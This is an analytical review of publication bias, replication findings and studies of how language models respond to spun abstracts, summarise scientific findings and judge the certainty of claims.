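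A reader who knew the publication rates could correct for them. Language models also learn from papers about publication bias, including several of these, so they may have some of the information they need to do the same. But they may not use it when they predict a study's result.

### What replications have found

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The replication effects were, on average, half as large as the original effects.

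The most recent large programme covered more fields and found a somewhat higher replication rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The work was part of SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

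Counting each paper equally, 49% of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, 40% found no significant effect, and 10% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation explained (the correlation squared) fell from about 6% to 1%. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the samples were small and the differences between fields were not significant.

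The replicators chose only positive claims, which probably explains only a small part of the decline. Estimates selected for being high tend to be lower when measured again, but this choice left out few published claims, because almost 90% of all claims in a sample of 200 papers from the same pool were significant.

A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, as Tyner and colleagues stress. The new study may differ from the old one in some way that matters, or it may miss a real effect by chance. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the published ones, but published effects tend to be inflated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the median sample size of 545 participants has only about a 65% chance of a significant result. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, because both studies may share the same flaw.

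The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original estimate to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, so a replication can count as a failure because it found a much larger effect. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, so the original result affects whether the replication counts as a success.

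### The null result gap

Chauhan uses the term "null result gap" for the difference between the share of hypotheses that papers present as successful and the share that survive testing. Chauhan estimates this gap at 56 percentage points for psychology, based on the replication rate from 2015, and at about 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology.

Chauhan's formal definition counts a hypothesis as surviving if it is true or replicates, but a true hypothesis can fail to replicate. For the treatment with a true effect of 0.2 and a published average of 0.50, a replication team that wanted a 90% chance of detecting the published effect would recruit about 85 people per group. Because the true effect is only 0.2, the team would get a significant result about a quarter of the time. The gap is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if surviving means replicating, but zero if it means being true, because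 the treatment does work. The literature overstates the size of the effect, and the gap does not measure that error.

The choice of replication measure matters almost as much. With the figures from Tyner and colleagues, the gap is about 0.90 − 0.49, or roughly 0.40. With the most and least generous of their 13 measures, it would be about 0.15 or 0.61. (Even this is a rough calculation, because they replicated only positive claims.)

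Chauhan picked fields with unusually well-documented replication records and does not claim they represent all of science. Researchers may have examined those fields so closely because they already had doubts about them. Chauhan expects smaller gaps in parts of mathematics and engineering, and describes all the estimates as order-of-magnitude figures.

Computing has this problem too. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods.

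### The amplification index

Chauhan also argues that automated research systems widen the gap. Such a system retrieves papers, generates hypotheses or summaries from them, and uses another model to evaluate the output. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier for how much it favours positive evidence, and multiplies the three to get an amplification index of about 2.18 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2).

The general idea is plausible. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that retrieved only the earlier, positive studies could propose new research on ego depletion even if it read those studies correctly.

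But the figure of 2.18 comes from multipliers that Chauhan chose after looking at research on related problems, and Chauhan says that nobody has yet measured them in a working system. The retrieval multiplier of 1.4 is partly based on the finding by Franco and colleagues that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Chauhan concedes that a 40-point difference is not the same as a multiplier of 1.4. The finding also concerns which studies get published, whereas retrieval concerns which published studies a search finds. Publication bias is already part of the null result gap, so multiplying the gap by a number partly based on publication bias risks counting it twice.

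The other two multipliers have similar problems. Chauhan bases the generation multiplier on evidence that models overgeneralise when they summarise papers, and the evaluation multiplier on evidence that models acting as judges favour longer answers or answers in a certain position. Neither kind of study measured how strongly a model favours positive findings over null ones.

It is also unclear whether the index includes the gap. Chauhan first defines it as the product of the three multipliers, then includes the gap and gets 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. A difference between two shares can't be greater than 1, so 1.22 can't be the size of the gap after amplification. Chauhan interprets the value as a sign that the system has little pressure left to take failures into account.

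Chauhan points out that lower multipliers still produce amplification, since even 1.1 at every stage gives 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out a stage that corrects the bias. A system that searched specifically for failed replications might have a retrieval multiplier of 0.6. With Chauhan's other two multipliers unchanged, the product would be about 0.94, a slight reduction.

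## Experiments that show models spun and neutral versions of one abstract

Chauhan's multipliers are guesses, but researchers have measured a closely related quantity, how susceptible a model is to spin in its prompt. In the most direct test, Yun and colleagues reused the 30 pairs of spun and neutral cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment on clinicians. The versions in each pair differ in length by at most 25 words, and each trial they describe had at least 100 patients.

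The 22 models included seven proprietary ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight general-purpose models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3. The other seven were models adapted for medicine. All 22 date from 2023 or 2024, so they are far less capable than the models of 2026.

### Detecting spin, rating treatments and writing summaries

In the first task, the prompt briefly explained what spin is and asked whether an abstract contained it. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The models averaged 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. (The paper elsewhere gives the average as 0.76. This looks like a slip, because its averages for the three groups of models, 0.75, 0.64 and 0.63, work out at 0.67 overall.)

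A fuller prompt may help. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, and the model reached 95.8% accuracy on 60 abstracts that appear to be the same ones. Both results may overstate how well models would do on new abstracts, because the published versions had been online for years and the models may have seen them in training.

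In the second task, the models answered the same five questions as the clinicians, giving only a number from 0 to 10. On average, they rated the treatment's likely benefit 3.38 points higher when they read the spun version, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. The difference was smallest for BioMedGPT 7B (1.24) and largest for AlpaCare 7B (6.05), but these two models sometimes failed to give a valid number, so their figures are unreliable. For each of the other 20 models, the difference was more than 1.35 points, the upper end of the clinicians' confidence interval.

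Being able to detect spin did little to protect models from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised nearly every spun abstract when asked, but when the prompt didn't mention spin, it still rated the benefit 2.50 points higher for spun abstracts than for neutral ones. Yun and colleagues also tested five families of downloadable models at more than one size, and in four of them the largest model's ratings shifted more than the smallest's. Llama 3's ratings, for example, shifted by 4.40 points with 70 billion weights and by 2.20 with 8 billion.

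The third task was to summarise each abstract in language that a fifth grader could understand. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. The summaries of spun abstracts led to higher benefit ratings, by almost exactly as much as the abstracts themselves had:

| Model giving the ratings | Shift when it read the abstracts | Shift when it read the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
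| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The summaries therefore seem to have passed on most of the spin without adding much. Yun and colleagues consider it unclear whether models amplify spin when they summarise, and no human readers rated the summaries. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised the spun abstract of a leukaemia trial. It wrote that the drug hardly changed how long patients lived, and a few sentences later that using it "was a good thing for survival". When it summarised the neutral version, it wrote that the drug was no better than the standard medicine.

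### How much of the shift is reasonable

The two versions of an abstract often report different results, so the 3.38 points don't measure the effect of rhetoric alone. The two breast cancer abstracts include different secondary results, but both give the primary outcome in full, so a careful reader should reach much the same view from either.

The versions differ more in another pair, from a trial that tested an addition to colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, for finding precancerous changes. In the passages that Yun and colleagues print, the spun version reports detection rates of 14.4% with the addition and 11.4% without it, but only among women whose earlier test had shown mild abnormalities. The P value of .035 comes from a one-sided test, meaning a test for a difference in one direction only. The usual two-sided test would give about .07. The neutral version reports the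 rates for all women, 21.8% and 19.9%, with a P value of .143.

GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 from the spun version and 3 from the neutral one. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the spun version reports a larger difference and stronger evidence for it. An expert reading the spun version would suspect that the authors had picked a favourable subgroup, but could not work out the overall result from its figures.

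The neutral versions may also push ratings too low. Both examples above conclude that the treatment was "not more effective", and *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls that reading of a nonsignificant result the most dangerous error in interpreting trials. A model that accepts whatever conclusion it reads will overrate a treatment after the spun version and underrate it after the neutral one, so the shift in its ratings is the sum of the two errors. To separate the errors, researchers would need a third version with the same results and no conclusion, or an expert judgment of the correct rating.

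Clinicians read the same pairs of abstracts and had the same reasons to change their ratings, but they shifted far less, which suggests that most of the models' shift was excessive. It's hard to tell exactly how much was excessive because the clinicians could think before answering, while the models had to give a number immediately. The models may also have spread their ratings more widely over the scale, in which case a 3-point shift would mean less for a model than for a person.

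### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. In the first, they told the model correctly whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, they gave it its own label from the detection task. In the third, they asked it to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. In all three, they also told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin.

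The researchers repeated the experiment with 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. For this larger set, GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions the human editors had used.

| Prompt | Average shift, 30 original pairs | Average shift, 150 partly synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
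| Model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detect spin, then rate | 1.14 | between 1.05 and 1.99 |

On the original pairs, asking models to detect spin first worked better than giving them a correct label, even though their detection was often wrong, so the label's accuracy can't explain the whole improvement. Considering spin just before rating may make a model check the results more carefully, or it may only make the model harsher. Yun and colleagues mainly report the gap between the two versions' ratings, so a prompt that pushed all ratings towards zero would also appear to work.

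The models seem to have been partly just following the instruction to be sceptical. With the detect-first prompt, AlpaCare 7B overcorrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower after the spun abstract than after the neutral one. The prompt also helped some models much more than others. With it, five of the 22 models shifted less than the clinicians, but Med42 70B still shifted by 3.60 points.

The models detected spin less accurately in the second set, averaging 0.60, which may be why their own labels didn't help. Yun and colleagues say the baseline shift was smaller because a model wrote the neutral versions, and GPT-4o may well have left some spin in. The shift may also be smaller because GPT-4o seems to have worked only from the abstracts, whereas the human editors could add results from the full papers. If so, the second set comes closer to changing only the wording, and 1.99 is the better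 estimate of the effect of rhetoric. But the two sets also cover different fields, and no clinicians rated the second one.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models, but there are related tests of more recent systems. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the trial abstracts the same and changed the slant of the patient's question, for example from "Does X work for Y?" to "Does X not work for Y?" They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used another model to judge whether two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence.

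The answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked a positive and a negative question. The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pressing one view over four turns (78.4% against 70.7%). Slanted questions therefore had some effect, but a small one compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency. The slant also came from the user, so the result is only weak evidence of how these models would respond to spin by a paper's authors.

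Two other experiments changed the authors' wording, using machine-learning papers instead of medical abstracts. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in confident and in cautious language, telling it to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim unchanged. Six models reviewed the versions separately and scored them from 1 to 10.

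All six models tended to score the confident version of a paper higher than the cautious one. The confident version got the higher score 1.3 times as often as the cautious one with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2.7 times as often with GPT-5.5 and 7.0 times as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average differences were modest, at 0.1 to 0.8 points, and GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score for 72% of the papers. But a small difference can move a paper across the acceptance threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of papers reached the acceptance score only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Rewriting papers to resemble native or non-native English had little effect on scores, so the models weren't reacting to just any change of style.

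Most of the difference seems to come from a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Part of this penalty may be justified, because authors who hedge heavily may know of weaknesses that readers can't see. A hedge also changes how strongly a paper asserts its findings, even if the data stay the same.

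In the other experiment, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied six features of the writing in 120 ICLR submissions. The feature most like spin was how much a paper emphasised its favourable comparisons. More emphasis raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points across five reviewing models, and less emphasis lowered it by 0.30. A prompt that asked for strict reviews lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but it didn't consistently make the models less sensitive to rhetoric. Asking a model to be strict may therefore be a poor substitute for asking it to look for spin.

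These effects are much smaller than 3.38 points, which fits the suspicion that that figure partly reflects differences in the reported results. But the effects may also be smaller because the models were newer and read whole papers, which gave them far more evidence to weigh against the rhetoric.

### False medical claims in authoritative wording

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how models respond to false medical claims in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, but Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. They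 also selected 140 false claims from social media and validated a set of invented clinical scenarios.

The basic prompt asked the models to identify false information. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of prompts with discharge notes but only 8.9% of those with social media posts. In the press release, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that for these models the wording of a claim matters more than whether it is correct.

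That comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Cold milk is a fairly plausible remedy, more so than the rectal garlic in one of the social media claims. A single false line is also easier to overlook in a long, otherwise accurate note.

The study has better evidence from prompts that added different kinds of support to the same claim. Models accepted false claims more often when told that a senior clinician had confirmed them or that ignoring them could have serious consequences. The other eight kinds of argument reduced acceptance or made no significant difference. For example, HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that acceptance fell from 31.7% to 11.9% when the prompt appealed to the claim's popularity. The models did defer to medical authority, and they may defer to a journal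 abstract for similar reasons.

A senior clinician's opinion is evidence, so some deference is sensible, but a model shouldn't let that opinion outweigh medical knowledge it already has. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Larger models had no such advantage in the spin experiment, perhaps because knowing more medicine helps a model reject a false remedy but is less useful for judging "treatment A".

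### Whether medical training makes models easier to sway

All these experiments changed the prompt, not the models' training, so they cannot show what effect pretraining had. If learning from spun papers made models more susceptible to spin, one might expect further training on medical text to increase the shift. In a rough comparison using the results from Yun and colleagues, the seven biomedical models shifted by an average of 3.41 points and the 15 general models by 3.37.

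Comparing biomedical models with the general models they are built on gives mixed results. BioMistral 7B, which is Mistral 7B trained further on biomedical papers, shifted by 1.67 points, compared with 3.90 for Mistral. Med42 and OpenBioLLM, which are built on Llama 3, shifted as much as Llama 3 of the same size or slightly more.

Medical training didn't make models better at detecting spin either. The biomedical models had an average accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.64 for the general models that anyone can download. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result on a narrower task, judging whether a trial's reported outcome matched its planned primary outcome. BioMistral did better than Mistral with a simpler prompt, but worse when the prompt also told the models to reject partly reported outcomes.

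This is only weak evidence against a link between spun training text and susceptibility. The general models had probably already learned from many medical abstracts, and further training can change how well a model follows instructions. Post-training may matter more than either factor, because it can teach a model to rely on the documents in its prompt.

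## Comparisons of model summaries with the papers they summarize

A model may overstate a finding even when authors report it carefully. Researchers test for this by asking a model to summarise a paper, then checking whether the summary claims more than the paper does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested 4,900 summaries from ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek.

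The models summarized abstracts in 4,300 cases and full medical articles in 600. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals. The other half came from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that Peters and Chin-Yee class as multidisciplinary.

### Three kinds of broadening

The coders looked for three ways a claim about results can become broader. A model may turn a claim about a particular group or number of people into a generic, which is an unquantified present-tense claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It may change a result from past to present tense, so that it no longer describes only what happened in one study. Or it may turn a description into a recommendation.

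For example, one abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option". The summary changes "was" to "is" and turns a result about the participants in one trial into a general claim about the drug. It doesn't tell doctors to prescribe dulaglutide, but the paper lists a nearly identical phrase from another summary as a shift to recommendation, so this phrase may count as one too. A summary counts as broad if it contains at least one broad claim.

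The summary also leaves out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and it calls the drug safe, which the quoted conclusion did not. The coders did not record these changes. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control" would leave out the same details but would not count as broad. "At weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, dulaglutide is superior to placebo over 26 weeks" would include them and still count as broad.

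The overall result depended on tense. For the four older models, the paper counts each kind of broadening separately in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This largely follows from the definitions, because a generic has to be in the present tense. New recommendations were rare. GPT-4 Turbo added them in only 5 of 200 summaries when simply asked to summarise.

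A summary can also broaden a claim without adding spin. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense makes the claim broader, but it does not make a treatment look better.

The coding seems reliable. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third recoded 100 of them without knowing which ones were model summaries. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

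### Differences between models

The researchers tested all ten models on the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one. One prompt asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
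|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

According to the paper's abstract, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the counts in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already broad. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20).

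Peters and Chin-Yee also write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to be broad. That figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of broad texts divided by the number of others, so they rise steeply as the share of broad texts approaches 100%. That share was 89% for the summaries, about four and a half times the 20% for the abstracts.

They report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did broaden claims, though much less often than LLaMA 3.3 or ChatGPT-4o. With the simple prompt, 22 of its summaries were broad where the abstract was not, and only 2 were not broad where the abstract was. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests.

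Newer models generally did worse than older ones from the same developer. ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview, was the exception.

### Prompts and temperature

Asking for accuracy backfired, raising the odds of a broad summary by a factor of 1.90 across the models tested (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect was largest for DeepSeek, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly.

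Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they have not tested this explanation. Simpler explanations are possible. A model may not treat "is effective" as an inaccurate version of "was effective", in which case the instruction would not make it keep the past tense. The instruction may also lead to longer summaries, which have more room for broad claims.

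Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. The researchers therefore recommend low temperatures, but they collected only 400 summaries at 0, and a later study of certainty found the opposite.

### Models and human summarisers

The researchers compared models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). At that ratio, if 30% of the experts' summaries made a broad claim, about 68% of the models' would. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

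The figure of 4.85 is an average over quite different models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, with odds ratios from about 2 to 6.5. The ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include Claude.

The human summarisers also set a high standard because they were specialists writing for other specialists. The models received no instruction about their audience. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, who have more reason to hype findings, might overgeneralise more than these specialists did. Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration in press releases differently, so it is unclear whether models do worse than press officers.

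### Is a generic an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that the study measures how closely summaries follow the wording of abstracts, and that departing from this wording is often reasonable. Abstracts are short and cautious, while discussion sections cover what the results might mean more widely. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation, so a broader claim may be appropriate.

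Grawitch is right that a broader claim is not necessarily wrong. If dozens of good trials show that statins prevent heart attacks, "statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a fair summary even of a paper that reports only one of those trials. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Their study therefore shows that models strengthen claims, but not how much of that strengthening goes beyond the evidence.

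Utrecht University's news item about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, states that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the coders measured the breadth of the conclusions, not their accuracy, and the 73% comes from one model with one prompt. The news item is a small example of the exaggeration that Sumner and colleagues found in university press releases.

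The argument about discussion sections is weaker. The results of Thelwall and of Boutron, Dutton and colleagues suggest that discussions tend to be more cautious than abstracts. The models also had the full text of the 100 clinical articles, including the discussions, and their summaries were still much broader than the articles.

Brevity doesn't explain much of the result either. A short summary has to leave out doses and durations, but the coders did not count those omissions. They did count changes from past to present tense, which barely shorten a summary.

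A change of tense could still be harmless if readers took "is effective" and "was effective" to mean the same thing, and researchers can test whether they do.

### How people and models rate generics

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and biomedicine. Most of the second group worked in those two fields. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants saw one version of each and rated, from 1 to 5, how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same task 50 times each.

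Across all groups, people and models rated past-tense claims 0.36 points less widely applicable than generics, and hedged claims 0.30 points less, so wording affects how readers understand a finding. Past-tense claims were also rated slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, which suggests that scientists lose little by using them.

The table shows how far the ratings of the main groups differed from those of laypeople.

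| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likely use or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Laypeople were less sceptical than experts in the relevant fields but more sceptical than both models. By the paper's estimates of how much ratings vary, ChatGPT-5 rated credibility about 1.1 standard deviations higher than laypeople did, a large difference, but rated how widely the claims applied only about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

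The paper presents these figures as differences for generics, but they are probably averages over all three wordings, because they nearly match the results of a simpler analysis that assumed the same group differences for each wording. The gap between models and laypeople on how widely a claim applies was wider for past-tense claims than for generics. The models seem to treat scientific conclusions in general as credible, with no special tendency to do so for generics.

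Peters and colleagues offer several explanations. Developers may train models to favor scientific sources to limit misinformation, which could make the models accept scientific claims too readily. Models also lack the political and cultural motives that lead some people to distrust scientists. Or the models may draw on more background knowledge. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus, and some of the claims, such as the one about statins, are well established. Even then, publication bias may have made the literature the models rely on look too positive.

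The researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right, because they had no correct rating for each claim. High ratings only for well-supported claims would suggest knowledge, while high ratings for weak claims too would suggest excessive trust. The 50 chats also all used one model, so they can't be treated as 50 independent readers. They show that ChatGPT-5 repeatedly rates claims highly, but not that models in general do.

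Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to understand. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it 4% of the time. An earlier version of DeepSeek had often written broad summaries in the 2025 study, so a model's stated preference may not reliably predict what it writes.

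### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 coding on a large sample with newer models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. But Grawitch used only one article, the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, and calls the test anecdotal.

The closest later study measured certainty instead of breadth. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as news. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but GPT-5.4 mini's answers were closer to the average human view than a typical person's were.

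Even in plain paraphrasing, the five main models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings. Three of the five raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two were roughly balanced. The researchers also tested larger models on the news task, with mixed results:

| Model | Findings made more certain | Findings made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
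| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Journalists reporting the same findings changed the level of certainty only 24% of the time, although they were writing in different circumstances.

When Belem and colleagues moved from single sentences to whole abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims. All five main models raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Summarising whole abstracts is closer to ordinary use, but the researchers have not yet checked the judgments of certainty against human ones.

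The study is also relevant to several questions from the 2025 paper. Differences in length did not fully explain the changes in certainty. Setting the temperature to 0 made these changes more frequent, mostly by adding certainty, so a low temperature does not reliably prevent them. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to add unsupported content reduced shifts in both directions. Only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases, and about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

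Tests of factual accuracy have had mixed results. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored 1,800 summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of registered clinical trials, and found that unsupported claims were the main failing of all three. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each about papers on microbes and cancer. Those answers may still have broadened the papers' claims, because a reviewer looking for false statements could easily accept "is effective" in place of "was effective".

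Some of the newest models can also err towards caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained.

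Some of this caution was justified. Two annotators read the full papers to check some of the revisions GPT-6 Astra made when prompted to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Whenever both called a change a retraction, at least one of them did not consider the original claim supported. But they also checked qualifications added by three models, and most of these gave a careful reader no new information.

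Several 2026 models therefore still tend to overstate claims, though not all do, and the tendency depends heavily on the task. Revising a paragraph for reviewers is different from summarising it for the public, so GPT-6 Astra may still broaden claims when it summarises.

Models may also be changing scientific writing, though the evidence is indirect. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. Researchers may be using models that remove hedges, but changes in topics or in who writes the papers could also explain the drop. If models are responsible, later models will be trained on text that earlier ones made less cautious.

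### What a careful source reveals

In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, summaries of spun abstracts added little spin, but ratings of a treatment's benefit may barely change when a summary changes the tense of a finding. When the source is careful, any added breadth or certainty must come from the model or the request, so comparing summaries with careful sources can reveal a tendency to overstate findings that spun abstracts would hide.

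In the 2025 data, 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts were already broad, compared with 20 of the medical ones. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals shows that, with the simple prompt, two older models stayed close to that 88, with 91 broad summaries from GPT-4 Turbo and 83 from LLaMA 2. On the medical abstracts, where past-tense reporting is the norm, the same models wrote 50 and 51. They may have been writing up every finding in the style that is usual in other sciences, although the multidisciplinary count also had little room to rise.

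That would be a learned way of writing rather than an inflated belief. Belem and colleagues tested for beliefs by asking models how much they agreed with each finding. Agreement had almost no relation to whether the models then made the finding sound more or less certain (a correlation of about −0.1). This is some evidence against the idea that models strengthen claims because they believe them.

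A learned style could come from abstracts and science journalism in the pretraining data, or from post-training that rewards clear and confident answers. Peters and Chin-Yee mention both possibilities, as do Belem and colleagues, but both teams tested only finished assistants. To separate the two sources, researchers would need to give the same careful abstracts to base models and to the assistants built from them.

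## What models say and predict about findings without a source in front of them

Researchers test a model for inflated beliefs by asking it about findings, or asking it to predict results, with no source in the prompt. A model with such beliefs should predict overly favourable results or endorse findings that later research has overturned.

If a model has inherited its optimism from the literature, it should overestimate the effects in new studies, even when it can't have seen the results, because published effects tend to be too large. Errors that go equally in both directions would not fit this explanation. Overestimates are only weak evidence for it if the method used to get the predictions would have produced them anyway.

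### Forecasts and simulated participants

In a forecast, the model reads a description of an experiment and predicts how large the effect will be. In a simulation, it answers the experiment's questions as if it were a participant, such as a retired teacher in Ohio. The researchers repeat this for many invented people, with and without the treatment, and the difference between the two averages is the predicted effect. Forecasts test a model's beliefs about research better, because a simulation can go wrong just from portraying people badly.

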